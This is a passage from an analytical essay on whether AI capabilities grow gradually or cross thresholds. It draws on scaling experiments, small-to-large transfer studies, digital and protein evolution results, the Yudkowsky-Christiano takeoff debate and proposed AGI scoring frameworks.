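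The second comparison adds little independent evidence because it includes the same four changes as the first, and both measured totals fall short of the prediction by a factor of about 2.7. The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The measured total of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs give a total of 2.7. The total from individual runs is arguably fairer to compare with the predicted 3.55, since the separate gains come from a model of one size. The gains still don't multiply, but the shortfall is much smaller.

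Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than the original Model T, because the engine doesn't suit the other parts. Swapping parts one at a time can therefore overstate what each has contributed, and multiplying the results counts the incompatibilities repeatedly.

A second experiment has a similar shortfall, although Patel and Han (2026) emphasise how little the improvements interact. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and compared their scores on ten benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, which would multiply to 44-fold. But they report a combined gain of 1.57-fold per year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

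Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because an additive model explains 88% of the variation in scores. As with Liu's 92%, an additive model can fit this well even when interactions matter. The smaller joint gain may also arise because equal increases in benchmark score need not correspond to equal multiples of computation.

### An advantage that grows with scale

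Gundlach and colleagues tested whether gains change with size by training transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They estimated that no model can get its loss below 1.9, because text is never fully predictable, and subtracted that amount from every loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 2.5.

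For each design, the remaining loss closely followed a power law:

L − 1.9 = A × C^−α

Here L is the loss, C is the computation, and A and α are constants for that design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If both reach the same loss, the transformer's gain is proportional to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would stay constant.

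The transformer with the four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, very close to the modern transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these parts bring roughly the same gain at every scale. If the small difference is real, the combined gain would double over a ten-million-fold increase in computation, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 90-fold over the same range. Because the parts were tested together, one part's gain could still grow with scale while another's shrinks. The researchers did test the optimiser separately, and its gain hardly changed with scale.

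Gundlach and colleagues identify one other gain that depends on scale, which comes from changing how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. Under the Kaplan scaling rule, published in 2020, developers with ten times as much computation would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. The later Chinchilla rule increases both by similar factors. By their formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOPs and a gain of about 3.4 at 10^22, so a developer who compared the rules at the smaller scale would have seen no reason to switch.

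The researchers then extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new scaling rule 3.7, and all the scale-independent improvements about 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, which add. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

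These results support validating most parts one at a time. The effects of the activation function, the position encoding and the normalisation were visible in a tiny model, and their combined effect changed little with size. Even the transformer was clearly better than the LSTM in the smallest comparison, so a team that tested it there would have kept it. This is what a gradualist would expect. But the team would have valued it at about 8, though its value eventually reached the hundreds, and might have chosen to work on something else. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms may harm small models and help large ones, in which case a small test would reject them.

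People who believe in thresholds can cite this as a reason for caution, but the experiments don't test their main claim, because even the smallest transformer had all its parts.

### Progress that depends on the baseline

Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more computation. Its algorithms will seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. A comparison with the previous year's design will show no improvement.

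Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of transformers with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays twofold relative to ordinary transformers, and both results are correct. A halving time such as Ho and colleagues' eight months may therefore reflect growing budgets as well as new ideas.

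The assumption that mixture of experts always gives a gain of 2 may be wrong. Forethought cites two later estimates, a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs and a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOPs. The estimates differ considerably, but in both, the gain grows with computation. If the gain does grow, Gundlach and colleagues have understated how much progress depends on scale.

A team that reports a component's gain should name the baseline and the scale of the test, because a new memory component may greatly improve an agent that has no memory but add nothing to one that can already search its own notes.

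### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. Training it took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 estimate extends the fitted curves to more than 50,000 times as much computation. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the fitted losses at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

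The result may also depend on tuning. The researchers found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. They also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most software progress, which agrees with Patel and Han's small-scale result.

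The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grew across the sizes tested. The 88% figure is much less certain because it depends on the extrapolation and on the assumption that developers followed the two scaling rules.

### Gains that shrink or reverse

Small tests can also overstate a component's value. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at the largest. Two optimisers could also swap rank during training, so a team that stopped both runs early might choose the wrong one.

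Data filtering shows the clearest reversal between small and large scale. Developers usually remove low-quality pages from the text they collect from the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of that sample. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when training used little computation, but the best results when models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough.

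Part of the reason may be that filtering leaves less text to learn from. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so a large model had to be trained on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues also suggest that a large model can train on bad text without disrupting what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity for both. Models with 330 million parameters eventually benefited even from extra documents with the words in random order.

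For the full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will beat text filtered by one standard method at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times more than the largest training run they cite, so filtering is still worthwhile. Their prediction is an even longer extrapolation than Gundlach's, but their method is useful because they measured how the crossing point moved as they increased the amount of text and the size of the model. Testing filtering at only one size would have given no warning of a reversal.

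### Changes that do not carry over

A component can also fail to carry over between two models of similar size. In 2021, Fedus, Narang and colleagues rebuilt many proposed transformer improvements in one shared codebase and tested them on models with about 223 million parameters (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*). Most brought no meaningful benefit. The ones that helped tended to be minor changes, to make the model larger or slower, or to have been developed in that same codebase. Implementation errors probably don't explain the failures, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said they were correct.

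Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two clearly helped after a correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Among the changes that did train at the larger size, those that had helped at 1.2 billion still helped, and those that had harmed performance still harmed it. The ranking of the helpful changes shifted, but some shift was likely because many of the differences between them had been close to the noise level.

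Zhao and colleagues also found that one change to the attention mechanism raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 16 percentage points. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss could therefore make this change look nearly harmless.

### Choosing training data with small models

The most direct way to test small experiments is to make a decision using small models, train the large ones anyway, and count how often the decision was right. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for training data in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of collections, they then checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

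Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right collection in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Training one of these models took roughly 2% of the computation needed to train the largest. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong, though some of those may have been near-ties. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it. This can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another, but none of the eight led to better decisions than using a single small size with the same amount of computation.

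How well small models predicted large-scale results depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models already gave good predictions on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions from even fairly large ones were hardly better than guessing. A benchmark is useful for prediction if scores differ widely between collections of training data, or if they vary little between repeated runs on the same collection.

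The choice of score also mattered. The average probability that small models gave to the correct answer usually predicted the large models' accuracy at least as well as the small models' own accuracy did. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful, but choices based on the probability score were right about 80% of the time. This is a practical use for the smooth scores that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended. But the probability score did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy tended to become the better predictor as the small models approached the size of the large ones.

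Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every collection, whereas a company would tune the settings to suit its data. In one of their experiments, a small model did better when trained on a standard collection than on a version with more duplicates removed, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the result.

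They explain this by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on a test text is approximately

−aη + ½bη²

where a measures how well the training text points the model towards the test text, and b measures how much the loss surface curves in that direction. Suppose one collection has a = 1 and b = 10, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first lowers the loss more. At 0.05, the second does. When the learning rate is very small, the squared term almost vanishes and only a matters.

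Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a much lower learning rate than usual. They tested this on 23 data collections, tuning the larger models separately for each one. The correlation between the small and larger models' rankings of the collections was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. The small models predict text less well when trained this way, but they are more useful for choosing data. Neither this study nor *DataDecide* went beyond 1 billion parameters, so a reversal that happens only in much larger models would not appear in their results.

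The team with the memory module could test it with three sizes of model from the same family, adjusting the instructions to suit each, and see how the benefit changes. If the memory adds 8 points to the smallest agent's score, 5 to the next and 2 to the largest, the team should hesitate before building it into a still larger agent. If the benefit grows with size, even a small gain may justify keeping the memory. Three results near zero would be harder to interpret, because some techniques, such as getting a model to write out its reasoning, first showed a benefit only in very large models.

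## What evolution shows about functions that need many parts

Natural selection also acts on changes to a working system, usually one or a few at a time. A mutation that appears in one organism tends to spread if it helps that organism leave more offspring. Selection does not favor a mutation because it might be useful later in combination with others. Yet this process produced general intelligence at least once. Simon drew on evolution to argue that complex things need stable intermediate stages. People who believe in thresholds also draw on it, because human abilities seem to have appeared suddenly.

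### Chimpanzees and humans

Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and the brains of the two species have the same main structures. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes the human brain as three or four times as large, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but no extra module for engineering. Yet only humans have built anything like a spacecraft, and they have travelled to the moon.

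In the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection cannot have added many genes in the time available, so "a small design enhancement" to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life must be enough to make it generalise far more widely. Early humans used their brains to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and much the same brains later designed nuclear plants. To illustrate, he imagined that chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and that adding reflection produces a human. In that case, anyone who tested the first four components on engineering problems would have found almost no ability to solve them.

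Christiano's answer, quoted by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that natural selection was hardly favouring the abilities that set humans apart. A chimpanzee's success does not depend on science or technology, so it would not be surprising if some simple change made chimpanzees much better at both. Passing on knowledge helps a group enormously, but the individual who does it gains very little. The traits that selection favours can therefore improve smoothly while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

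AI Impacts similarly replies that it is unclear whether humans were much better than earlier hominids at surviving and prospering in the short term. Selecting for humanlike success could presumably produce creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. AI Impacts also doubts that the difference lies mainly in individual intelligence, since language may have made groups far more intelligent than their members.

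Yudkowsky accepted that progress might look somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a place where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability", so such places exist among possible designs and AI developers might find one too. In his view, Christiano had explained away the one known case without showing that a smoother route exists.

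Yudkowsky reasonably infers that if a small change to one kind of brain had very large effects, some designs lie just short of a large gain, but it does not follow that every route to general intelligence passes through such a design. In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which somebody breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. He leaned slightly towards expecting their progress to be about as abrupt as that of humans, while another commenter expected it to be smoother.

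### What culture adds to the comparison

Culture could create a threshold even if brains improved gradually. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The chain of learners, counting the one who fails, then has 1/(1 − p) members on average, the same formula as for the nuclear pile below its threshold. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the average length from 10 to 20. Ngo uses this example to suggest that small improvements in memory or social skills could make culture much more useful. One commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. For example, catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. The number of skills a species can pass on might then grow gradually, although each one takes hold abruptly.

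Once culture exists, it changes much faster than genes. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns is passed on. According to the essay, human evolution is a very bad guide to AI training because developers do not run a slow outer process that discards nearly everything each learner learns. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second search process, running in many brains at once, that led to discoveries such as fire and specialised trade.

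These accounts weaken the inference from brains to AI, but they still involve a jump. It happens in the population rather than the individual brain, when a new ability to pass on knowledge makes existing abilities far more valuable. Researchers would need to compare humans and apes on particular mental abilities to find out how much of the difference lies in individuals. AI Impacts says that a radical human advantage in those abilities could strengthen the case for a threshold.

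Even then, the comparison would not show whether the cause was a new component or just a larger brain. The species in between are extinct, so nobody can test them, remove parts of their brains or add missing parts. Researchers can run all of these experiments on simpler systems.

### Evolving a function that needs 35 instructions

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports experiments in Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors could replace, insert or delete instructions, and the original program's offspring had an average of 0.225 mutations each. Each new program replaced an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster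 tended to take over.

A program was rewarded with extra speed for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two simplest doubled its speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, which makes it the reverse of XOR. The programs' only logic instruction was nand, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nand operations, coordinated with other instructions that move data around. A program that got even one of the 32 bits wrong got no reward for EQU, so the standard was as strict as an exact-match test of a language model.

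By the end of the experiment, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU. In the one population the researchers examined in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. If EQU is the only measure, the program's line of descent looks like an extreme version of Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component mind, because it scored zero through 110 steps of mutation and then gained the whole function from a single mutation.

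The mutation that first produced EQU completed a structure that had evolved largely through selection for other functions. Of the 35 instructions needed for EQU, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 to the original program, 26 of them before any program in the line could perform EQU.

To test whether the simpler functions mattered, Lenski and colleagues ran another 50 populations in which they rewarded only EQU. None evolved it, although these populations produced about 76% more different programs on average. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, still far below the 46% in the original experiment.

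However, no particular simpler function was essential. The researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, in all 36 combinations, with ten populations for each. At least one population evolved EQU in every case, and 34% of all the populations did.

This supports a different gradualist claim from Christiano's. He expects slightly worse versions of an ability to come first, but the experiment did not reward programs for performing EQU slightly badly. The useful steps were other functions that shared some of EQU's parts. The team with the memory module might therefore look for tasks where memory is useful without a planner, such as remembering a user's preferences, even if the module still doesn't improve performance on the errands the team cares about.

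The experiment is less helpful for choosing those tasks. The researchers knew that all nine functions could be built from the same instruction. Lenski and colleagues respond to the charge that they "stacked the deck" by noting that evolutionary theory requires useful simpler functions. That is a fair defence of the biology, but AI designers have no comparable list of simpler functions that lead to general intelligence.

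### Steps that did harm at first

Of the 111 steps that led to EQU in the population studied in detail, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%. Step 110, however, destroyed the program's ability to perform the simple function NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting set of instructions, but one of them produced the offspring that could perform EQU.

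To test whether the harmful mutation was necessary or just happened to be present when the useful one arrived, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and the function disappeared. Across all 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation immediately before it had been harmful when it appeared in five cases, and reversing it destroyed EQU in three of those. This test covered only the last mutation before EQU, so earlier harmful mutations could also have been necessary.

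In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function that the parent could perform. Twenty of the 23 mutations would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned no reward. Anyone who judged the mutations only by the older functions would therefore have rejected most of them.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared digital populations in which they blocked harmful mutations with populations they left alone. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led to improvements that the other populations could not reach. In a plain-language account of the work, Covert calls these events extremely rare and says that nobody can predict which harmful mutations will lead to improvements. Cowperthwaite, Bull and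 Meyers (2006) found that later mutations surprisingly often turn a harmful mutation into a beneficial one. Both can be true, since many of these reversals may lead only to results that evolution could have reached another way.

These results do not justify a general policy of keeping harmful components. The 18 harmful steps come from the ancestry of the eventual winners, so they exclude harmful mutations in lineages that died out. The population also risked very little on step 110, because thousands of other programs carried on without it. An engineering team could limit its risk similarly by keeping a few experimental versions alongside its main system. A rule that accepts only immediate improvements would have blocked this population's route to EQU, but other populations may have reached EQU without needing a harmful step.

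### Five mutations and 120 orders

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, mapped every route between two versions of a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in the gene together make bacteria highly resistant to one of these drugs, cefotaxime. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations, put each into *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand. The amount rose from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations to 4,100 with all five, a factor of about 47,000.

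| Mutation | Effect on the original gene | Effect when added last | Settings in which it helps, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G238S | × 16 | × 2,900 | 16 |
| E104K | × 1.5 | × 11 | 15 |
| A42G | None | × 2.0 | 12 |
| M182T | No clear effect | × 2.7 | 8 |
| g4205a | None | × 1.4 | 8 |

The five mutations can occur in 120 different orders. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that mutations arise one at a time, that each either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next arises, and that a mutation can spread this way only if it raises resistance. Under these assumptions, a population can acquire the mutations in a given order only if each of the five steps raises resistance.

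Three of the mutations do not help the original gene, which rules out the 72 orders that begin with one of them. Of the other 48, 30 fail at a later step. Eight of the remaining 18 begin with G238S and ten with E104K. These 18 orders are not equally likely. Half of all populations will follow four of them if every helpful mutation has the same chance of taking over, or only two if mutations with larger effects have a better chance, which is more realistic.

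M182T becomes useful only after G238S because of how the two mutations affect the enzyme's stability. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump together. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active, and the original enzyme has little need for extra stability. Once G238S is present, adding M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32, or about 23-fold. M182T resembles a memory module that becomes useful only once the planner is added, except that G238S also creates the problem M182T solves.

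Suppose an engineer could measure resistance perfectly and tried each of the five mutations once, in random order, keeping it if resistance rose and otherwise discarding it for good. The engineer would end up with all five in only 18 of the 120 possible orders, or 15%. An engineer who retested the discarded mutations after every success would always end up with all five, because each incomplete combination has at least one missing mutation that improves it. Keeping mutations that make no difference would also help, since 76 of the 120 orders contain no measured drop in resistance.

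Retesting does not always work so well. *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) notes that sign flips can also create several separate peaks. A population on a low peak cannot improve by any single mutation, however many times it retries. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* describes how another protein can sometimes avoid such traps by a longer route, gaining a mutation and later losing it.

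### From logic functions and enzymes to minds

A function's parts can be useful before all of them are present, even if the function needs every one. EQU could not lose any of 35 instructions, yet selection assembled it from pieces that were mostly useful along the way. So an ablation of a finished mind could show that ten components were all necessary, but a mind with nine might still have been useful for something.

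One counterexample cannot show how often complex abilities have such a route. A logic function in a 60-instruction program is very small compared with a mind, and the researchers chose which functions to reward. The enzyme is weaker evidence about abilities that need every part, since the G238S mutation alone brings a 16-fold gain. Weinreich and colleagues also chose five mutations they knew worked well together. When they applied their model to a second protein, at most 29% of the possible mutation orders were open to selection. They left open whether interactions between different molecules restrict evolution in the same way, and a brain depends on many such interactions.

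Engineers can also install three components at once, so they can take some routes that selection cannot. But selection could act on millions of variants, while a team building large AI agents may be able to test only a few dozen.

Human evolution is some evidence that general intelligence can grow out of systems that worked at every stage. Human ancestors did not have to do well on anything like a test of general intelligence, and their brains could have been useful for finding food or managing rivals. Luck may also have played a larger part than usual. In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one commenter raised the possibility that culture needed 50 mutations to happen at once. That would be extraordinarily unlikely on any one planet, but only a species to which it had happened would be able to ask about it. The commenter did not think this had happened, and the gradual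 growth of hominid brains makes it less plausible, but we cannot rule it out from a single success.

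## Whether separate ability scores add up to general intelligence

Evolution produced general intelligence from systems that worked at every stage, but developers cannot use this to measure how far a particular AI has come. Goertzel and Wigmore complained that nobody could show that a machine was 25% or 50% of the way to human level. Researchers have since tried to measure such progress by testing AI on the separate abilities that psychologists measure in people.

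These abilities are things the system can do, whatever mechanisms produce them, whereas the memory module in the running example is a component. *AI Evaluation* (2014) treats tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as "constructs" that researchers infer from performance on the tasks. An agent with a good memory module may fail a memory test because its planner never looks anything up. An agent without one may pass because its language model can still read the whole conversation at once. So a memory score does not show whether an agent has a memory module.

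### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and chose ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

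| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The storage tests check, for example, whether the AI can recall a grocery list or the ending of a story from an earlier conversation. The retrieval tests check how well the model recalls knowledge it already has and whether it makes things up. People can grade a system by hand and may disagree about the result. The published scores are in whole points, so a model that scores 0 on reasoning could improve somewhat without its score changing.

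Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a strength in one ability can hide a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text to read, such as all of a program's code. This takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. It can also hide the value of a new memory module. On a short task, the long text and the module may each be enough alone, so removing the module would make no difference. Developers would have to test the module on tasks that require more information than the text can hold.

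### A profile without a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also has ten items, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once. The researchers propose three stages of evaluation:

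1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers, and an independent group should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. For each faculty, calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages that, by design, describes what a system can do but not how it does it. The researchers also recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from everything around it. The team with the memory module could still use the framework to judge that component, but it would need to profile the system both with and without the module.

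Leaving out a total does not entirely avoid the question of how to combine the scores. One profile the researchers describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Whether a system meets this standard depends only on its weakest faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher, but it must still be below half.

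The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This claim is much weaker than the threshold view, which predicts failure at nearly everything. The framework was still largely a plan when they published it in March 2026, because they lacked good tests for several faculties, including learning and attention.

### How the formula takes a side

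Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Fourati wants a measure that rewards balance, and uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the n scores multiplied together. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Lowering p reduces how much a high score can make up for a low one.

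GPT-5's profile shows how much the choice matters. The table lists each ability on a scale from 0 to 100 and includes hypothetical profiles for comparison.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as scored in 2025 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with visual processing raised from 40 to 70 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
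| 57 on every ability | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 100 on nine abilities, 0 on the tenth | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Under the arithmetic mean, better vision and better memory each add 3 points to GPT-5's total. Under the geometric mean, better memory adds 54 points and better vision adds none. These differences come from the choice of formula and reveal nothing new about GPT-5. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean has assumed, as a gradualist might, that a missing ability lowers the total by at most a tenth, while someone who uses the geometric mean or the minimum has assumed that it reduces the total to zero. The resulting total therefore cannot be evidence about which assumption is right.

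Instead of choosing a single exponent p, Fourati averages the results for all values from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. (Fourati starts from an arithmetic mean of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57.) Zeros would break the formula, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number, and the result can depend heavily on that number. The published geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16, but it would be 0 with a true zero and about 39 if the zero were replaced with 1 out of 100.

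Fourati supports the new scores by noting that they are close to the models' results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-4 scored about 6% on one test, and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on another. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Results on an easier test would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

The strict formulas also give implausible results for some people. Someone blind from birth would score zero on tests that use pictures, so their geometric mean would be zero however well they did on everything else. Some people with severe amnesia can hardly form new lasting memories but can still reason and hold a conversation. Neither condition removes general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to take a position in between. They add the scores, but they also compare a mind to an engine limited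 by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be severely limited, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

### Why human test scores rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Fourati takes this to mean that abilities reinforce one another. The psychologist Charles Spearman had offered a different explanation in 1904, that a single general factor, g, contributes to performance on every test. If g is a real property of the brain, such as its efficiency, people with more of it will do better on every test, even if none of their abilities helps any other.

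In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the pattern does not require a common cause. In their model, called mutualism, abilities help one another to grow during childhood. A larger vocabulary may help a child reason, for example, and better reasoning may help the child work out what new words mean. The model adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. Each ability eventually settles at the level

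xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach by itself, mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Suppose there are only two abilities, each helps the other with m = 0.2, and their K values are unrelated but vary equally from person to person. The finished abilities will have a correlation of 0.38, although they have no common cause.

Mutualism and a general factor, g, can produce the same correlations between test scores from a single date, so those scores cannot show which explanation is right. Improving one ability and checking whether others improve later is more informative. Mutualism predicts that they will, whereas they should not if g is the only link between abilities.

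Mutualism resembles Goertzel's cognitive synergy because the parts of a mind help one another in both, but mutualism does not necessarily produce a threshold. Suppose a mind has up to ten abilities, each of which would reach a level of 1 by itself and helps all the others equally.

| Abilities present | Level of each with weak help (m = 0.05) | Level of each with strong help (m = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
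| 6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Losing one of the ten abilities lowers the other nine by about 8% with weak help and by half with strong help. The strong-help column looks much like what Goertzel and Wigmore describe. Correlations between people's abilities are some evidence of which case is closer to the truth. If the K values are unrelated and vary equally, any two abilities will correlate at about 0.21 in the weak case and 0.92 in the strong one. Psychologists usually find correlations well below 0.92 between different kinds of mental test. If this simple model is roughly right, losing one ability should weaken a human mind without crippling it. But a few central abilities may give much more help than the rest, and losing one of those could do far more damage.

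Correlations across people are also weak evidence of what a single mind needs. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better stereos, but a car runs without a stereo. Computation may similarly be a common cause of AI capabilities, since Hendrycks and colleagues cite research in which many of them rise with the computation used to train the system. Yet GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage.

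### Intelligence or a collection of skills

A total score can also rise because a system has acquired many unrelated skills. Krakauer and colleagues would not call this emergent intelligence. They define an emergent capability as success at a task that comes with a new, simpler internal description of it, and emergent intelligence as the use of a few such descriptions to solve a wide range of problems. For example, physicists use the inverse square law to describe gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot turn one into another, so even a large collection of calculators does not amount to a gifted mathematician.

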